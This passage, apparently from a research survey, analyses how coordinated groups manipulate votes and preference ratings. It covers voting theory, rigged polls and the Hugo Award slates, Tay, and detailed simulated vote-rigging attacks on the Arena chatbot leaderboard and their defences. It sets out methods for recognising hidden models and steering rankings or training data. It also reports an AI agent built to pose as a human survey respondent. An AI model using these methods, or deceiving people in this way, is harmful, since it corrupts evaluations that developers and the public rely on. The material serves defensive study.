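Procaccia and Rosenschein also proved that if one option has the highest expected score, a coalition that is a vanishing share of the electorate almost certainly can't stop it from winning. For example, if 51% of a million honest voters support A over B, A's expected lead is 20,000 votes, and a coalition of 2,000 has practically no chance of making B win. The table shows how many coordinated votes B would need for about a 98% chance of winning.

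| Honest support for A | With 10,000 honest votes | With 1,000,000 honest votes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 2,000 |
| 51% | 400 | 22,000 |
| 55% | 1,200 | 102,000 |
| 60% | 2,200 | 202,000 |

When honest voters split evenly, a coalition needs only ten times as many votes to sway the result if the number of honest voters grows a hundredfold. When 60% of them support A, the coalition must still be roughly a fifth the size of the honest electorate, because A's expected lead grows in proportion to $n$, while the random variation around it grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. Collecting more honest ratings therefore protects a clear preference much better than it protects a close contest.

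These calculations assume that honest voters vote independently. Raters may have read the same instructions or news, so their opinions can shift together. If honest support for A were equally likely to be anywhere between 45% and 55%, leads of tens of thousands would be common, and 2,000 votes would raise B's chance only from 50% to about 51%. Xia notes that researchers have widely criticised the usual assumption that all rankings are equally likely. His result covers a much wider range of voting patterns but still requires votes to be independent.

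The threshold also concerns which answer wins, whereas training may depend on the margin. In the million-vote example with an even split, 2,000 extra votes give B a Bradley-Terry lead of only 0.004. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, a model trained to the exact optimum would choose B about 51% of the time. The square-root threshold matters more when a tiny lead decides the outcome, as it does for first place on a leaderboard or when a developer keeps whichever of two versions has more votes. On an obscure subject with 100 evenly split honest ratings, 20 coordinated votes would usually be enough to win, and the larger margin would also affect training more.

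### Some rules resist large coalitions better

A coalition can include only people who would benefit from changing the result, which limits its size if honest voters broadly agree. In *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, Durand (2026) calculated how much agreement each rule needs before it becomes safe from coalitions of any size. In his model, a certain share of voters have the same ranking and everyone else ranks the options at random. When the electorate is large, some group of voters can almost always gain by misreporting together if that share is below the rule's threshold, but almost no group can if it is above.

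The Borda count has one of the highest thresholds, $(m-2)/(m+1)$ for $m$ options. With three options, 25% of voters must share a ranking before the rule becomes safe. With ten options, the figure is 73%, compared with 29% for plurality voting, where the option with the most first choices wins. This is bad for pooled comparisons, because they behave like a Borda count and often involve many possible answers.

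Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, has a threshold of zero, so in a large electorate any amount of shared preference is enough. Suppose a coalition wants to replace the current winner W with D. While D is still in the race, anyone who ranks W first among the remaining options prefers W to D and has no reason to join. The coalition therefore can't reduce W's first-choice votes, whereas under a Borda count its members can lower W's score by ranking W below options they like less.

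Durand tested the model on rankings from Netflix and FairVote, an election-reform group. It predicted well which rules were more vulnerable, but was less accurate for a few, including some based on last-place votes. However, instant-runoff voting needs each voter's ranking of the options, which a dataset of separate pairwise comparisons doesn't contain.

### Computational difficulty as a defence

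A rule might still be safe in practice if nobody could work out which false ballot to submit. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed this defence in 1989. *AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010) recounts that the three researchers' first finding was discouraging, because a simple procedure quickly finds a useful false ballot for a single voter under the Borda count and many other rules. Researchers did identify rules, including a version of instant-runoff voting, for which the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly as the problem grows.

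An NP-hard problem can be easy to solve in most cases. If there are only a few options, a computer can check every combination of ballots a coalition might submit. For the Borda count with more options, a later method sometimes misses a successful manipulation, but in those cases it would have found one if the coalition had one more member.

*Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (Walsh, 2009) studied veto voting, in which the option with the fewest last-place votes wins. A standard search program solved the simulated cases almost immediately, even when the coalition was close to $\sqrt{n}$, where the difficulty was uncertain in theory. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (Walsh, 2010) found that working out how a coalition should vote under instant-runoff voting became easier as the coalition grew. The hardest cases involved coalitions smaller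 than $\sqrt{n}$, which seldom have enough votes to succeed. Mossel and colleagues concluded that worst-case difficulty is a poor barrier to manipulation.

Computational difficulty is an even weaker barrier for preference data, because a rater who wants to promote one kind of answer can choose it whenever it appears, without calculating anything. Lack of information is a more serious obstacle. Raters usually can't see the other votes, so they can't easily judge how many votes they need. Most studies of computational difficulty assume that the coalition does know how everyone else voted, so that any difficulty they find would also exist when the coalition knows less.

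### Voting under several identities

A strategyproof rule stops voters from gaining by misreporting their preferences, but they may still gain by submitting more ballots. A rule is false-name-proof if nobody can benefit from voting again under another identity. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof but not false-name-proof, since each Sybil account adds another vote. Choosing a random ballot isn't false-name-proof either, because an attacker with 500 of 10,000 accounts has a 5% chance of deciding the result. The $k$-times-worse theorem doesn't address this problem, because it assumes the $k$ raters are different people.

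*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies every rule that treats all options alike, never penalises anyone for voting, and is false-name-proof, meaning that no one gains by voting under extra names. Such a rule may sometimes ignore the votes and choose an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random, adopts one if every voter prefers it to the other, and tosses a coin if they disagree. A vote of 999 to 1 therefore leads to a coin toss. If the rule gave the 999 votes any advantage over the single vote, people would have a reason to create more accounts.

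This result assumes that extra votes are free. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) considers a choice between two options in which each extra vote costs $c$, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. Under the best possible rule, if both options have some support, the leading option's chance of winning starts at 50% and rises by $c$ for each vote of its lead, up to 100%. An extra vote therefore never gains the person casting it more than it costs. If $c$ is 0.1, a lead of five votes settles the result. As the electorate grows, this rule becomes almost certain to choose the option that most people prefer.

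Coalitions undermine this solution because their members can share the cost. When 1,000 people split the price of one extra vote, each pays a thousandth of it but gets the full benefit of a better chance of winning. To remove their incentive, the rule must respond much less to each vote. With $c$ still at 0.1 and a large electorate, an option with twice as many votes as its rival would win only about 57% of the time, and it would need about 148 times as many to be certain of winning. A price that deters a lone attacker can therefore fail to deter an organised group, unless the developer accepts a rule that often picks the option with fewer votes.

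Developers can also try to limit the number of identities each person has and account for any extra ones that remain. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* (Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer, 2012) models the number of identities per voter as random, with a distribution that depends on the safeguards in use. It also proposes a statistical test for judging the result of a two-option vote in which some people may have voted more than once.

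## How organised groups obtain votes on rating platforms

No organised rating campaign has been publicly confirmed to have changed a deployed AI model. Most of the evidence on how groups obtain votes and what they pay for them comes from online polls, awards and surveys.

### Five sources of votes

An organiser with an audience can recruit real people for almost nothing, but a public appeal also alerts the platform. Recruits don't need to know the options. *A Proportional Voting System for Awards Nominations Resistant to Voting Blocs* (Quinn and Schneier, 2016) points out that people who haven't read any of the books on a list can vote for it because they share the views of whoever wrote the list.

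An attacker can avoid recruiting voters by creating Sybil accounts, which are multiple accounts under one attacker's control. Each must meet the platform's requirements for new users, such as a phone number or a fee. John Douceur, then at Microsoft Research, named the technique in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a network can only test whether each account has its own resources, such as computing power. An attacker with ten times an ordinary user's resources can then pass as ten users, or as any number if the tests don't all run at the same time. A company that collects ratings can act as the central authority, but strict identity checks also deter honest raters.

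An organiser can also buy existing accounts, or pay their owners to vote as told. Joining a paid annotation workforce takes time and requires passing the developer's screening, but the attacker earns wages for it. AI agents can rate in place of people, which makes labour cheaper, though each agent still needs an account that the platform accepts.

### The 2009 Time 100 poll

In 2009 Time magazine asked the public to rate candidates for the world's most influential person. Time (2009) announced that the winner was moot, the 21-year-old founder of the message board 4chan, with 16,794,368 votes and an average rating of 90 out of 100. The first letters of the top 21 names spelled "marblecake, also the game", an in-joke among the people who had rigged the poll.

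Music Machinery's *Inside the precision hack* (2009) is a blogger's account of an operation to rig an online poll, based on what an organiser told him. About a dozen people did the core work, and a thousand or more ran the voting software they had written. At first the poll did not check who was voting. One program cast 10 million votes in two weeks, about 3.3% of the poll's total.

Time then added a CAPTCHA, which made voters type distorted words to prove they were human. The software stopped working, and the group began voting by hand. According to Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009), its members cast about 200,000 votes this way, after tens of millions by software. Some of them spent more than 40 hours on it. Voting by hand was far slower, but the group had already built up its position with software and needed relatively few more votes to restore the message. Luis von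 Ahn, who led the CAPTCHA project, said the attack would have failed if Time had used the test from the start.

The group also tried to corrupt the CAPTCHA's own data, which is the part of the episode most like an attack on preference data. The service, reCAPTCHA, showed each person one word whose correct reading was known and one that text-recognition software had failed to read, and used people's answers to label the unread word. The group planned to give the same false answer for every unread word until the service accepted it.

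Von Ahn explained that the attack couldn't work because the service handled over 400 million tests a week and sent each unread word to several randomly chosen users, so 200,000 false answers would seldom coincide on the same word. He estimated that the group needed at least 100 times as many false answers to make any progress, and that it would still have faced other defences. The attackers could submit plenty of labels but, like many paid annotators, couldn't choose which items they labelled.

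### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter, in March 2016. Users soon got it to post racist and abusive messages. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people".

These users supplied text, not ratings. Many of the worst tweets came from people telling Tay to repeat their words, which required no learning. Tay is therefore good evidence of how quickly a hostile crowd can gather around a public chatbot, but weak evidence that such a crowd can change a model through training.

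### The Hugo Awards slates of 2015

The Hugo Awards are science fiction prizes chosen by members of Worldcon, an annual convention. In 2015 each member could nominate up to five works in a category, and the five works with the most nominations became finalists. Members then ranked the finalists in an instant-runoff vote that included a "No Award" option.

In 2013 the author Larry Correia began urging his blog readers to register and vote in the Hugo Awards for science fiction and fantasy. His campaign, which became known as the Sad Puppies, published a slate of recommended works in 2014 and got a few of them onto the ballot. In 2015 Brad Torgersen published a new Sad Puppies slate, and Theodore Beale, who writes as Vox Day, published an overlapping one called the Rabid Puppies. Works from the two slates took all five places on the ballot in seven of the 17 categories. In six more, every eligible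 work on the slates got a place.

The slates' supporters were a minority. Quinn and Schneier examined anonymised ballots for Best Novelette, a category with 1,044 voters, and found that about 29% of the voters nominated more slate works than other works. The rest spread their nominations so widely that only 24% of them named any of the five most popular works outside the slates. A bloc that concentrates on five works can easily beat a majority divided among more than a hundred. Honest votes in a preference dataset may be just as scattered if raters write their own prompts.

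Nicholas Whyte, who later administered the Hugo Awards, writes in *The 2017 WSFS Business Meeting* (2017), on the blog From the Heart of Europe, that about 125 disciplined voters could have taken all five places in Best Novella. The slates had around 300. A membership with voting rights cost 40 dollars in 2015, so 125 new members would have paid only 5,000 dollars in total.

The slates' only winner in the final vote was the film *Guardians of the Galaxy*, which had so many other nominations that it would almost certainly have been a finalist anyway. "No Award" won five categories, as many as in the prize's entire previous history. Opponents of the slates could keep the slates' works from winning, but they couldn't replace them with other works.

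### How E Pluribus Hugo counts nominations

Quinn, a statistician, and Schneier, a security expert, helped design a replacement during discussions on a science fiction blog. Its supporters named it E Pluribus Hugo (EPH), "out of many, a Hugo". Voters fill in the same ballot as before, but the count proceeds in rounds:

1. Each ballot is worth one point, divided equally among the works on it that are still in the race.
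2. The administrators add up each work's points and, separately, the number of ballots that name it.
3. They take the two works with the fewest points and eliminate whichever of them appears on fewer ballots.
4. They divide the points again among the remaining works and repeat the process until only the finalists are left.

Suppose 400 people vote, and a bloc of 100 all nominate the same five works. The other 300 fall into five groups of 60, each with its own favourite. Each member of these groups nominates the group's favourite and one obscure work, and no obscure work appears on more than 20 ballots. Under the old rule, each of the bloc's works has 100 nominations and each favourite has 60, so the bloc fills all five places with a quarter of the voters.

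Under EPH, each of the bloc's works starts with 20 points, each favourite with 30 and each obscure work with 10 or fewer. The obscure works go out first. Their supporters' points pass to the favourites, which rise to 60 each. The two lowest scores now both belong to the bloc, so its works start eliminating one another. Each has 25 points when four are left, 33 when three are left and 50 when two are left, which is still below 60. The last one collects all 100 points and survives. With six finalists, the current number, the ballot has five favourites and one work from the bloc. (The example assumes that small differences in support settle any ties.)

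Quinn and Schneier use the comparison in step 3 to let the number of ballots decide each elimination, because a voter can't increase that number by leaving other works off. Eliminating works on points alone would also hold the bloc back, but it would give voters a reason to name only their favourite and keep their point undivided. If many did so, most ballots would name only works with no chance, which would make a slate stronger.

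### How much EPH limits a bloc

Quinn and Schneier added simulated blocs to the 2014 ballots from six categories, with every member of a bloc nominating the same five works. The table shows what share of all voters a bloc had to make up to reliably win three, four or all five places. The table also includes EPH+, a stricter version in which a ballot gives each work a ninth of a point when five remain on it, a seventh when four remain, and so on.

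| Places won by the bloc | Old rule | EPH | EPH+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 10.5% | 26% | 35% |
| 4 of 5 | 12.5% | 36.5% | 49% |
| 5 of 5 | 19% | 54% | 66% |

Real slate voters were less disciplined. When Quinn and Schneier modelled the bloc on how people actually voted in 2015, it had to make up 39% of voters to take every place under the old rule and 69.5% under EPH.

EPH would have changed the 2015 ballot less than might be expected from these figures. The slates would have lost one place in six categories and two places in two others. Every category would have had at least one finalist from outside the slates, but Schneier (2016), in *Analyzing EPH*, acknowledged that the reduction didn't seem like very much. In Best Novelette, the slates would have kept four of the five places. Only about 17% of all voters had named one of the leading works outside the slates, so most of the majority's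 points were lost when obscure works were eliminated. EPH gives a bloc roughly its share of the ballots that still count at the end, which can be much larger than its share of the voters.

A bloc can gain slightly more by dividing its votes strategically than by voting for its whole slate. Quinn and Schneier argue that the gain is at most one place if nobody outside the bloc likes its works. Winning that extra place would require an accurate forecast of the weakest rival's points and nominations. They expect a similar limit when the bloc's tastes overlap with other voters', but didn't prove it.

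Whyte calculated that under EPH the slates would have needed 84 votes for one place in Best Novella, 191 for two, 310 for three, 416 for four and 621 for all five. At 40 dollars per new membership, the votes for all five places would have cost nearly 25,000 dollars, compared with 5,000 without EPH.

EPH needs each voter's complete ballot to divide the points, so a developer couldn't use a similar method on an anonymous pool of comparisons.

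### What happened after Worldcon adopted EPH

Members approved EPH in 2015 by 186 votes to 62. Changes to the Hugo rules need approval at two successive conventions, so the 2016 awards still used the old counting method. Beale ran another slate that year and placed 61 of his picks on the ballot, according to File 770's *Will E Pluribus Hugo Survive Re-Ratification?* (2022).

In 2017, the first year of EPH, Beale listed only 22 candidates, usually one per category. Sixteen received enough nominations, but five were ineligible, which left 11 on the ballot. The convention had also raised the number of finalists per category to six while still limiting each voter to five nominations, so a single list could no longer fill a category.

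File 770 attributes the change of strategy to EPH and reports that Beale did too. But his support had also shrunk, and File 770 (2017) estimated that 80 to 90 people voted for the slate that year, compared with several hundred who voted for slates in 2015 and 2016. Whyte thought EPH was part of the reason nobody tried to capture whole categories, and declined to speculate about the other reasons. Since nobody ran a full slate, the 2017 vote didn't test how well EPH would work against one.

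The new rules seem to have done little harm to honest voters. In *Third of three posts* (2016), also on From the Heart of Europe, Whyte applied them to earlier ballots. The rules would have removed eight finalists in 2015 and 14 in 2016, and voters had ranked all of them below "No Award". In 2014, when slates had little effect, the rules would have removed only two finalists, both of which had done badly in the final vote.

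EPH does make it easier for a small group to win one place. A work whose supporters name nothing else gets a full point from each of them, whereas Whyte found that the average finalist in 2017 ended with 64.6% as many points as nominations, because its supporters' ballots also helped other finalists. Quinn and Schneier had expected voters to gain little by naming a single work, because doing so adds no nominations, but a work with enough points never reaches the comparison of nominations. Whyte welcomed this advantage as a way for fans of obscure work to get a finalist, but it helps an organised group in the same way. Margins can also be tiny. Worldcon 75 (2017), the convention that ran the first count under EPH, reported that one finalist for Best Fan Artist had survived an earlier round by 0.33 points.

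Members made EPH permanent in 2022. The same meeting voted 46 to 40 to stop people from transferring a membership after using some of its voting rights (Standlee, 2022, *Worldcon 2022 Day 3*).

### Bought votes at the 2024 Hugo Awards

EPH limits the influence of each ballot, but not how many ballots one person can pay for, and it applies only to nominations. In July 2024, that year's Worldcon announced that it had disqualified 377 of the 3,813 votes in the final round (Glasgow 2024, 2024). Many of these were for one finalist, who would otherwise have won. The administrators said they had no evidence that the finalist knew about the scheme.

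The accounts had obviously false names, including a run of names that were translations of consecutive numbers. The administrators had also received a confidential report that at least one person was paying for many people's memberships, by refunding them once they confirmed that they had voted as asked. The convention charged 45 pounds for a voting membership, so 377 votes would have cost about 17,000 pounds.

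The buyer had enough money but was careless about names. Glasgow 2024 disqualified only votes it positively identified as not coming from real people, so any real members who took the refund would have kept their votes.

### Fraud among paid AI raters

People who rate AI outputs for a living already have a reason to cheat, because they earn more by working faster. In June 2025 the magazine *Inc.* reported on internal documents from Scale AI, a company that hires contractors to write and rate training data. According to the documents, contractors on a project for Google submitted large amounts of what Scale AI called spam, including gibberish, false information and text written by chatbots.

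The contractors committed fraud for pay and had no agreed result in mind, so this was not a rating campaign. But it shows that people who ignore the instructions can get into a professional workforce and stay long enough to affect the data. A coalition that got in the same way would be harder to notice than spammers, because its members could do careful work on most items and misreport only on the subject they cared about. On a team as small as InstructGPT's, even a few members could have a lot of influence.

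### AI agents posing as people

Online surveys, like some annotation platforms, pay strangers small sums for their opinions. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that takes surveys while posing as a person. It keeps to an invented background, remembers its earlier answers and matches its writing to its claimed level of education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless or automated respondents.

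Each completed survey cost about five cents, while a human respondent would typically earn $1.50. The agent could also follow instructions to favour one side. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 false responses would have reversed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election, because the candidates were nearly level.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and two follow-up papers had overstated the danger and confused several separate risks. A study covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* found that chatbots had not yet infiltrated survey data. Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for surveys and AI training, employs one of the researchers who wrote the reply and two of those who wrote the study. Each group also includes a former Prolific adviser.

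The two sides were largely measuring different things, since Westwood showed what an agent could do and the study looked for agents already at work. A low count of AI respondents is reassuring about past surveys, but it doesn't show that a platform could stop someone who sent in a few hundred agents. Natalia Pinzón, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, who was not involved in the study, praised it to Retraction Watch. But she said the problem was broader and included coordinated fraud by people, who sometimes use language models to write their answers.

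## Vote rigging on public chatbot leaderboards

Four research teams have estimated how many false votes would change the ranking on Arena, the public leaderboard once called LMArena. All four simulated the votes on copies of Arena's data, so their estimates mostly apply to a leaderboard without Arena's defences.

### How Arena ranks models

In an Arena battle, a visitor votes between two unnamed models and sees their names only afterwards. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), written a week after the site opened, reported 4,700 valid votes and counted only those cast while the names were hidden. The rule still applies. Visitors can also choose which two models to compare, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, those votes don't affect the ranking.

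Arena fits a Bradley-Terry score to each model and ranks the models by score. Fleisig and colleagues explain that it converts the scores to the scale used for chess ratings. On that scale, a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%, and a 400-point lead means 91%. Publicly available models usually have an equal chance of appearing in a battle. When the chances are unequal, Arena reweights the votes so that the scores don't depend on how often each model appeared.

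Hiding the models' names is the main protection against rigging, and an attacker can't ask to see a particular model in a battle that counts. With 190 models, each equally likely to be chosen, any one appears in about 1% of battles. Arena also discards votes if an answer reveals the model's name.

### Recognising a hidden model

This protection is weaker than it looks, because models differ noticeably in how they write. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models and could recognise most of them with over 95% accuracy. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used its own method to correctly identify the source of 328 out of 360 answers that three models had given on the real Arena. Fleisig and colleagues tried a simpler method on three OpenAI models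 and were right 40–50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Huang and colleagues measured the 95% accuracy on sets in which half the answers came from the target model. On a leaderboard with 130 models, the target writes only about one answer in 130, so a 5% error rate would produce roughly seven false identifications for every correct one. Votes based on these errors would go to many different models and mostly add noise. The attack still worked in their simulation, which included a 5% error rate.

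### How many votes a change of rank takes

Huang and colleagues ran a simulation using about 1.7 million real votes. Their attacker votes for or against one model, and only after recognising it. They counted the attacker's votes separately from its interactions, which are all the prompts it sends, including those answered by other models.

| Change in the target's rank | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
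| From 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs around 65 interactions per vote because the target model rarely appears. Huang and colleagues estimated that the attack would cost about 440 dollars if Arena had no defences, with nearly all of that spent on learning to recognise the target.

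Rising four places takes eight times as many votes near the top as at the bottom. One reason is that leading models tend to have more votes already. The third-place model had 77,509 and the 129th-place model had 2,443. If each had won half its battles against average opponents, another 1,000 wins would add about 4 points to the third-place model's score and about 104 to the other's. But a high rank alone offers little protection. The leader had only 14,514 votes, which helps explain why 557 hostile votes were enough to push it into second place.

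The other reason is the spacing of the scores. Of the features Fleisig and colleagues tested, the number of rivals up to 50 points above a model best predicted how far strategic voting could raise it. In a crowded part of the ranking, a small gain in score moves a model past many others. A model near the top has fewer rivals to pass, and the gaps between them may be wider.

### Votes on other models

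An attacker who votes only in battles that include the target leaves about 99% of battles unused. Min and colleagues simulated an attacker who votes in all of them. As with burying, a vote between two other models can help the target by lowering a close rival's score. With 20,000 votes, this attacker raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only in the target's battles. In one test, the target rose five or six places even though it never appeared in the attacker's battles.

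These results are for an attacker who knows which models are competing. When Min and colleagues hid the models' names in half the battles, the gain fell to between four and six places. Adding up to 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the gain by no more than one place.

Min and colleagues also ran a more realistic test with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, in which the attacker had to recognise the models from their answers. The target model rose by about five places on average when the attacker could consult the past votes, and by about three when the attacker knew only the published scores. Arena releases some of its votes so that outsiders can check the ranking, but an attacker could use the same data to make their votes more effective.

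### Added models and chosen prompts

Fleisig and colleagues used 100,000 public votes on 55 models and let the attacker add up to 10,000 more. Strategic voting raised models by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose by more than ten. A quicker method, which doesn't recalculate the scores before every vote, raised models by at most 15 places but brought more of them into the top five.

In tests of strategic nomination, the attacker entered extra models to raise a target model's rank. Adding ten copies of whichever existing model helped the target most raised it by up to 15 places, though one to seven was more typical. Similar shifts may happen without an attacker. Including or excluding a single model family, such as Anthropic's Claude, moved other models by as many as four places. Randomly removing the same number of battles explained some of these shifts but not all.

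An attacker can also choose prompts that suit the target. If a model is unusually good in one language, extra battles in that language raise its overall score, even when every vote is honest. One model rose from 33rd to 18th through extra battles in Hungarian. The attacker doesn't need to recognise which answer is the target's, because the better answer is more likely to be from the target.

The largest gain in the study, 45 places, came from combining added models with chosen prompts and did not require any false votes. That gain was an extreme case, since only nine models rose by more than ten places under the combined attack.

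### Why the estimates differ

A vote in the study by Min and colleagues corresponds to an interaction in the study by Huang and colleagues. The 20,000 votes in the first study should therefore be compared with the 45,000 interactions needed to move from second to first in the other, not with the 696 votes. Min and colleagues also mostly tried to raise models from the lower half of the ranking, where moving up one place takes fewer votes.

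Fleisig and colleagues gave their attacker a much larger share of the votes. Ten thousand votes are 10% of their dataset, whereas 696 are 0.04% of 1.7 million. They found that the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's main text leaderboard now has more than 5 million votes, so a rise of two or three places that took up to 2,000 votes in their experiment could take up to 100,000 there. Arena's newer rankings for code and search, with around 100,000 votes each, are much closer in size to the dataset they tested.

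Part of this proportional growth comes from creating the larger datasets by resampling existing votes, which kept the models' leads about the same. Two models in a near tie could still change places with far fewer votes.

### Careless and malicious votes

Some bad votes are careless rather than rigged. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, compared the effects of both kinds on the rankings of three target models, using 55,000 Arena votes. Replacing 10% of the votes with random ones raised one model five places, lowered another five and left the third where it was. Replacing the same share with votes for the target model raised each of the three by at least four places.

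A 10% share is a strong assumption. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the battles, so the attacker would have cast more votes for the target than honest users cast in all the target's battles. Zhao and colleagues justified the assumption by pointing out that Arena shows new models more often.

They also found that disagreement with other voters is a poor sign of a bad vote. Four computer science students rated answers to open-ended questions, with clear instructions and unlimited time. Their agreement ranged from slightly worse than chance to 0.27, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A malicious voter who asks open-ended questions could therefore pass for an honest voter with unusual taste.

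### Attempts on the live site

In a note published with Huang and colleagues' January 2025 paper, Arena said it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. Nobody has publicly confirmed an attempt since. An anonymous Reddit user claimed to have won bets on the ranking by casting automated votes, but Arena's team replied that it filters out such votes.

Zhao and colleagues had already tested whether Arena would accept automated votes. On 13 October 2024 they used a program to send 100 prompts to the live site, got past its bot detection and voted only for ties to avoid favouring any model. The site accepted the votes, but Arena may have removed them before calculating the scores.

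The test also showed that an attack could be much easier around a model's launch. About 20% of the answers came from two versions of Yi-Lightning, a model released two days later. Each version therefore appeared in up to one in five battles, so an attacker who could recognise it would have needed about five interactions per vote instead of 65.

Betting gives people outside the AI industry a reason to rig votes. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes a market on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. The market pays out according to Arena's text ranking at noon, New York time, on 31 December, so a bettor could profit from a rigged ranking even if Arena corrected it the next day. Castle, which sells bot detection, cautions that the published simulations don't show what an attack would cost against Arena's current defences.

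### Defences and their cost to honest users

Huang and colleagues wrote the cost of an attack as

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

where $N$ is the number of interactions or votes, $m$ is the number allowed per account, and the three $c$ terms are the price of an account, the price of each action and the one-time cost of learning to recognise the target. A platform can do little about the last term, so most defences aim at the other two.

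Requiring a login makes accounts more expensive for attackers. It costs most honest users little because they already have an email address or phone number, but Huang and colleagues warn that they may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous. That would change the prompts and votes that the ranking is meant to reflect. In April 2026, Arena required a login for some features, including image and video battles, but did not list text battles among them. Arena refuses temporary email addresses.

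Rate limits reduce $m$. At 50 interactions per account per day, for example, an attacker would need 30 accounts for a month to complete the 45,000 interactions needed to reach first place. Huang and colleagues suggest basing the limit on ordinary use, perhaps at the median, although that would also restrict the busier half of honest users. Arena limits both the use of each model and the overall number of chats. It sets higher limits for people who log in, which gives honest users a reason to register. In August 2026 it was also testing a daily allowance of credits, which did not apply to text and code battles.

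A CAPTCHA before each vote would make every action more expensive for an attacker, but it would also interrupt every honest voter. Another option is to discount votes on prompts that someone has used before. Huang and colleagues estimated that each new prompt would then cost the attacker about $2.20. Moving a model from second place to first would cost about $99,000 if the rule covered every interaction, but only about $1,500 if it covered only those that end in a vote. Min and colleagues reported that their attack still worked on new prompts without further preparation, which would remove much of the expense. Either way, the rule would reduce the influence of honest people who ask common questions.

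Statistical tests can flag accounts that vote unlike everyone else (see "Detecting coordinated raters"), but an attacker who knows the public ranking can imitate normal votes on the models they aren't targeting. Huang and colleagues therefore considered publishing slightly inaccurate scores, so that anyone copying them would stand out. Adding more noise to the scores catches more attackers but makes the ranking less accurate. Arena's openness also weakens this defense, because people can estimate the real scores by running LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code behind the leaderboards, on the published votes.

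Min and colleagues tried discarding votes for a model when its opponent was expected, based on past results, to win more than 70% of the time. The most effective attacks still raised a model six or seven places, down from about ten. The filter would also discard up to 30% of honest votes in such a battle, because honest voters sometimes prefer the weaker model. A model whose early score was too low would have trouble recovering.

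Fleisig and colleagues suggest stopping people from viewing many battles without voting, because an attacker gains by waiting for the target model to appear. But people who have no preference might then vote carelessly. To counter attackers who choose their prompts, they propose grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, which would make rare kinds of question count as much as common ones. To counter attackers who add models, they tested a formula that gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models. The largest gain fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81 places. The formula would also give less weight to wins by legitimate new models with a low rank.

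Zhao and colleagues suggest asking voters to explain their choices, which could discourage careless voting and help reviewers spot false votes. But writing an explanation takes much longer than clicking, so fewer people might take part. Huang and colleagues concede that no defence would reliably stop a wealthy attacker who hires enough real people.

### From arena votes to training data

Arena's votes can reach AI developers in several ways. The company publishes datasets of prompts, the models compared and the vote results. It also gives developers conversations from tests of their unreleased models to help them improve those models. LMArena's *Learn how your votes power transparent AI progress* told visitors that the company shared some of their feedback with developers for the same purpose. In its announcement to users, LMArena said their preferences had already changed how models are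 trained.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined who receives Arena data and how useful it is. They estimated that OpenAI and Google together had received over 39% of it, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had received 29.7%. They also trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, and it scored 112% higher than its baseline on ArenaHard, an automatic test that its designers checked against Arena's human votes. The experiment shows that Arena data can strongly improve performance on Arena-like tasks, but it didn't test the effect of false votes.

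Votes can also influence a model before its release by helping the developer choose among several versions. In simulations by Singh and colleagues, privately testing ten versions and publishing only the best raised a company's score by about 100 points. Arena's operators rejected the study's conclusions, according to The Decoder, but LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* called some of the study's recommendations constructive. It also argued that fresh votes quickly remove the bias from picking the best version. Arena now marks such a score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model.

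New votes correct the public score, but too late to change which version the company released. If a version has an even record after 1,000 votes, 50 more wins raise its score by about 17 points, which could decide a close choice between versions. An outside attacker would first have to recognise the model, which appears under a codename and can't be studied elsewhere.

Companies have also adapted models to the voters. In April 2025 Meta entered Arena's leaderboard with a version of Llama 4 customised for human preference. Willison (2025) quotes Arena as saying that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and promising to update the leaderboard's rules. Meta's case didn't involve false votes, but it shows that a developer may adjust a model to please Arena's voters, whoever they are.

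A campaign large enough to change the leaderboard may still be too small to affect training. The 696 votes that put a model in first place were 0.04% of the simulated total, and a developer training on the full set would probably notice no difference. The false votes would matter more if the developer used only a small part of the data, such as battles on one subject, and the attacker had concentrated on that part. Removing false votes from the ranking protects future models only if Arena also removes them from the data it shares.

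The prompts that attackers choose can cause problems even if nobody trains on the votes. Fleisig and colleagues point out that researchers may reuse arena prompts to test later models. If someone filled the collection with questions that suit one model, those tests would also favour similar models.

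## False labels in a preference dataset

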